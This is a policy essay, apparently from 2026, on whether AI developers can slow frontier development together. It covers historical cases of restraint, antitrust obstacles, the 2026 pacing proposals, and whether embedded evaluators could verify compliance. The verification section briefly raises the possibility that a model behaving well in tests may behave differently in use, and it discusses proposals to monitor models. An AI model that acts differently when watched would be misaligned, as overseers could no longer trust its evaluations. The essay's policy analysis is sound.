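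If someone else would do the same work just as quickly and just as dangerously, that is a fair reply to the claim that one person could prevent a harm by refusing. A junior engineer at a large company with thousands of applicants could be that replaceable. A frontier developer is less likely to be, because it has only a few close rivals and they all watch what it does.

### Technologies that people held back

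In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace, who researches the future of AI, complained that people who feared AI would destroy the world had barely considered not building it. She argued that they had assumed a slowdown was impossible, although people have held back other technologies, including some valuable ones. Four cases show how much competition mattered.

| Technology | Who held back | Competitive pressure | For how long |
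|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists in many countries | Rival laboratories wanted to publish first | About seven months, from July 1974 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Most scientists, and dozens of governments | Weak, because few people wanted it | Since 1997 |
| Supersonic airliners | The US Congress | Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building theirs | Since 1971 |
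| Nuclear power | American electricity companies; the German and Italian governments | Other countries kept building reactors | About 30 years without a new order in the United States |

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, which the US government turned into guidelines for the scientists it funded. Researchers seem to have respected the pause, although they could have missed a famous discovery by waiting.

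The rules came under more strain once companies entered the field. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government hadn't yet approved, and later destroyed the results. The new company Genentech won the race for human insulin in 1978 with synthetic DNA, which the strictest rules didn't cover. AI companies in 2026 are more like Genentech than like Berg's colleagues, because they have investors to satisfy and don't depend on a public agency for money. Asilomar is a better precedent for short delays while developers agree on precautions, such as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI have tried, than for a long halt.

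Scientists have had a possible method for cloning people since 1997, when a Scottish team announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Many countries banned human cloning, although the US Congress never did, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. This restraint has lasted almost 30 years without a binding worldwide treaty. But countries gave up little by holding back, because Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, parents had other ways to have children, and no government thought it would lose power if a rival cloned someone first. They would give up more by restraining AI, because almost none of these conditions apply to it.

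Supersonic airliners resemble AI more closely, because governments saw them as a contest for national leadership. President Kennedy announced an American programme in 1963, when Britain and France were already working on Concorde. Congress stopped paying for it in March 1971 because of its cost, its noise and fears about the atmosphere. America's rivals took the lead, as supporters of the programme had warned, but it hardly mattered. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, the Soviet equivalent carried passengers for less than a year, and Boeing dominated long-distance travel with the slower 747. Premise 3 of the argument from competition was therefore true in this case, but premise 4 was false. The case offers little reassurance about AI, because the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that frontier AI will not be a similarly poor investment, and because AI, unlike an airliner, can help to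 design its successor.

Many countries turned away from nuclear power even though it was valuable. American companies ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978. Italy closed its last ones in 1990 and Germany in 2023, while France kept most of its own and China built dozens. Public opposition and stricter rules after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 were part of the reason in America, but orders had already collapsed because reactors cost too much and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Data centres, like reactors, are large, expensive and easy to find, so local voters can block them, as many did in November. Restraint can also do harm. Many countries that turned away from nuclear power burned more coal instead, and pollution from coal kills people.

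These cases refute the claim that people never give up a technology that someone could build. But none involved a technology that was as profitable as AI and also promised a decisive military advantage. The countries that gave up nuclear power could buy other fuel, and several of them kept nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's.

Critics of Grace's essay also objected that slowing AI development could make it more dangerous later. If companies paused training while chip factories kept working, they would have far more computing power when they resumed, and capabilities could then jump too quickly for safety researchers to keep up. This is a good argument against a pause that covers only training and ends suddenly, but a weaker one against pacing, which spreads progress out, or against limits on chips. Other critics thought Grace had grouped together measures with little in common, some of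 which wouldn't slow AI progress at all.

### When restraint failed

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible, and asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep their results secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its measurements that spring. That one laboratory's refusal defeated the plan, because the others gained nothing by hiding what everyone could now read. Similarly, when some AI companies publish the weights of powerful models, more cautious developers gain nothing by withholding comparable ones.

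The Soviet biological weapons programme was a worse failure. President Nixon ended America's programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its work, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The deception lasted until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted it. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too.

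Opponents of an AI slowdown fear this outcome, in which one side holds back and the other only pretends to. The United States could withstand being deceived because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its generals had never found biological weapons very useful in war. A country that gave up frontier AI while a rival secretly continued might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

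## Can rival AI companies slow down together?

Rival AI companies can cooperate on a lot of safety work, but a private agreement to slow down would risk breaking American antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. A law that slowed every American frontier developer would avoid that problem, but Congress hasn't passed one, and such a law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Most of the proposals companies and the White House made in 2026 are voluntary or leave out important details.

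A joint slowdown addresses the argument from competition because the rivals lose time together. If company A leads company B by two months and both lose three months, A still leads by two. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For this to work, the companies need permission to make the agreement, and each needs a way to verify that the others are keeping it. Enough developers also have to join that no outsider can overtake them.

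### What antitrust law forbids and allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. A company may still delay its own model, even if it hopes that rivals will do the same. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, without considering the benefits. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output.

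A pact to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a safety argument is unlikely to save a pact that a court sees as nothing more than such a limit. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had stopped its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that judges can't excuse an agreement on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous, and that an industry with such an argument should ask Congress for an exemption.

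The companies would have some counterarguments. In a 1984 case about college sports, the Supreme Court declined to apply the *per se* rule because teams can't sell games without agreeing on some rules. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project (Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). His argument fits a short delay for joint tests better than a general promise to slow down.

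| What the companies agree on | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sharing attack methods, security flaws and incident reports | Usually lawful, if they don't share prices, costs, customers or plans |
| Joint safety research and common standards | Usually the rule of reason |
| An outside auditor whose findings make all of them pause | Uncertain, because one company's failed test would limit another's output |
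| A contract to pause training or releases | Considerable risk of being illegal *per se* |
| A pause that the law requires | Lawful |

The last three rows follow Felstead's analysis of the schemes in *Coordinated Pausing*. Felstead also points out that OpenAI might have broken the law if it had carried out the promise in its Charter, since it would have had to agree with a competitor to stop competing.

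Antitrust law can also protect safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that met to set safety standards could likewise agree on weak ones.

John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had made trouble for themselves by calling their goal a slowdown, when they could have talked about shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect. That framing would help if the protocols were the agreement's real purpose, but a court could still recognize an agreement meant to delay everyone by six months.

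### What an exemption would require

In September, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's top lobbyist said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. A waiver is probably unnecessary for such talks but necessary for an agreement about pace.

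Antitrust officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work, but offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

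The companies lack official guidance on working together. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by mid-2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In September, the Justice Department was considering new guidance. One possible model is the agencies' 2014 statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The department can also review a particular plan in advance and say whether it would object.

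But guidance only describes what the two agencies intend to do. State attorneys general can sue under the same law, and so can private businesses and individuals, who bring most antitrust cases. Only Congress can remove that risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the rule of reason to joint research and to some bodies that set standards, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial.

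A narrow antitrust exemption could list the topics that companies may discuss, bar discussion of prices and customers, and require a government official to attend. It could also give smaller developers a say and expire after a few years. But if Congress is willing to pass a law on the pace of AI development, it could require the delay itself. The companies would then need no exemption, because the law, not an agreement between them, would be slowing them down.

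### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | Nobody, since it asks the US government to act | Nobody yet | Nothing |
| Amodei's three steps (September) | Anthropic, and OpenAI by its own promise, for the first step; others only if they agree | Embedded evaluators | The evaluators report it, but there is no set penalty |
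| White House Accord (September) | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company is supposed to fix the problem, but faces no legal penalty |
| Amodei's five principles (November) | Frontier developers, if Congress passes a law | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | Officials could block training, internal use or release |
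| OpenAI's "People must remain in control of the future" (November) | Frontier developers that adopt shared standards | Not named in press accounts | Not named in press accounts |

An open letter from employees of frontier AI labs asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures at release, including Amodei's, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios).

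In September, Amodei proposed, as a second step, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. As Holland & Knight describe it, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate might have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue. The companies might also limit computing power for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support.

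His November proposals would turn much of the plan into law. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they use it internally, and when they release it, and they would have to report serious incidents publicly. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that officials would need to follow clear procedures before blocking a model, and that obeying the law wouldn't protect a careless company from being sued.

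The wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors limits speed most directly, and a qualified agency could extend it. Suppose AI eventually becomes able to build its successor in 30 days, and each generation is much more capable than the last and has to help build the next. The wait would then lengthen the time between generations from 30 days to at least 90 to 120 days.

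| Waiting period | Generations per year |
|---|---|
| None | About 12 |
| 14 days, as at Anthropic now | About 8 |
| 60 days | About 4 |
| 90 days | About 3 |

The wait slows a company much less while human researchers still do most of the research, because they can keep working with the previous model. It therefore slows a company most when progress is fastest, which is when people have the least time to study each new model. A company might try to avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait.

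Amodei's fifth principle would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. An agency such as CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre, would set the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest any numbers (Diario TI).

OpenAI published its essay on the same day as Amodei's. It proposes limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. It also says developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that shared standards are also meant to stop careful developers from falling behind.

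OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of *p*, its perplexity is 1/*p*, so a model that always gives the correct word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and developers can often predict it before a large training run. They would all need to use the same secret text, because a model already trained on it would score too well.

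Perplexity could also miss dangerous progress. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and American companies now use much of their computing power for such methods. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, and has decided to publish its own progress on the measure.

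The White House Accord has commitments from more companies than any other proposal, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, and to stop them from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no common auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so one company's clean audit may mean less than another's. It does include the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

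### What could embedded evaluators confirm?

A company that slows down wants proof that its rivals have too. OpenAI complained in its November essay that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on those already public.

Embedded evaluators could inspect unfinished models and how a company trains them. With the right records, they could confirm that a large training run had not started, that researchers had not used a new model during its waiting period, and that nobody had skipped a planned test. Altman says OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).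 An evaluator could compare that argument with what the company did.

Some things would be much harder to confirm:

- that a project labelled as safety research doesn't also make the next model more capable;
- that the company isn't training a model on rented computers elsewhere, unless the evaluators can see its contracts and bills;
- that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well in use;
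- that researchers who are waiting to train a model aren't working out how to train it faster later.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, though thezvi says they have less access than employees do. They also have that access only because the company allows it, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. A law could give evaluators the right to see records and prevent a company from dismissing them for an unwelcome report.

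In a joint slowdown, the same evaluators could work at several companies and publish only whether each had followed the rules. The companies would then not have to share their plans with each other, which would protect trade secrets and reduce antitrust risk.

Catching a company isn't enough if breaking the rules still pays. Let *G* be what the company gains by breaking them, *q* the chance that someone catches it, and *F* the penalty. If it keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty deters it only if

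*q* × *F* > *G*

If a secret training run is worth $1 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, the fine must be more than $2 billion to deter it. The highest fine in the state laws on frontier AI is $3 million. The power to stop the company from using or selling the resulting model would deter it better, because it would take away much of the gain. Amodei's November plan includes this power, but the accord and his September plan don't.

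### Who would have to join?

The longer a slowdown lasts, the more developers need to take part. If a pact delays its members by three months, a developer that stays out can overtake them only if it started less than three months behind. The leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't slow down for long without the others.

Google is the most important of these companies. Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto, and Google signed the accord. But it released its Gemini 4 models that autumn. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement" (Freedom Bunker). Google could argue that it is already careful enough, so the other companies would need to agree with it on something more specific than "pacing".

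Meta's Mark Zuckerberg responded to Amodei without endorsing his plan. He argued that companies already have a strong reason to fix their models, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. This incentive applies to faults customers notice, but customers may still be satisfied with a model that helps someone else attack a hospital. Musk supported the September plan on behalf of xAI, and both xAI and Meta signed the accord. thezvi nonetheless doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for either company to game.

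The companies that called for slower progress have kept releasing advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. They aren't hypocrites for this, since they never promised to stop, but it gives their competitors a reason to ask for proof before slowing down themselves.

Developers that publish their models' weights are a problem for any agreement that relies on monitoring, because they can't watch how people use a model after downloading it. An American law could still cover the training and release of open-weight models made in the United States, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that Americans then download.

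The United States and China are talking about AI safety, but they have no agreement to slow development. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. At the November summit in Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed that humans should control military AI, VOA reported, while Trump rejected international regulation. The hotline could help contain an accident or prevent a misunderstanding, but neither it nor the agreement on military AI restricts training.

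Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety and also to restrict its access to chips, and these policies conflict. Tighter limits could keep China further behind and so give American companies more time to slow down, but they also support Beijing's complaint that the Americans want to hold it back (Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026)). It would also be difficult to check whether Chinese companies had slowed down. American officials can test the models those companies publish, but they would need inspections or good intelligence to know what the companies were training.

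### Who benefits, and who decides?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model may enter the market.

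Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they would gain from any rule that held back the companies behind them, though how much would depend on the rule. If every company lost the same amount of time, the leaders would stay ahead for longer. Paperwork requirements would also favour them. A capability threshold would delay the leaders first and let others catch up. But if the leaders passed it quickly and officials then made the test harder, it would hold back everyone else.

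Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the objection. A start-up could build ordinary products without following the new rules, but it would have to comply once its models became good enough to challenge Anthropic's. Gomez's complaint is therefore still a good reason to let outsiders and smaller firms help write the standards, and to have an independent agency apply them.

Another criticism is that the people making these proposals profit from them. Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the September essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. A safety rule can be useful even if the person proposing it makes money from it, so the rule's details are better evidence of its value than the motives behind it. Several details of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic. It would leave states free to pass stricter laws and courts free to award damages, and it would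 let officials stop Anthropic from using a model even inside the company. A company seeking only protection would be more likely to ask for a single weak national law and immunity from lawsuits.

The regulator could also make mistakes or be misused. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei devoted pages to making AI behave and none to making sure the officials with a "kill switch" behaved. An overcautious agency might block a useful medical model, or a president might use the agency to punish a company he disliked. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce these dangers. But companies make mistakes too, and wrongly releasing a model may do irreversible damage, while an agency that wrongly delays one can usually reverse its decision.

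The last common objection is that any pact without China will fail, but that depends on how long the slowdown lasts. By the estimates discussed earlier, American companies could probably spend a few months on safety work and stay ahead, but they would have much less time if automated research sped up sharply or if Chinese companies barely slowed down.

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). If such AI can't be made safe, a 90-day wait only postpones the danger. But a permanent ban would depend on China's cooperation far more than a short delay would, because the American lead would eventually run out.
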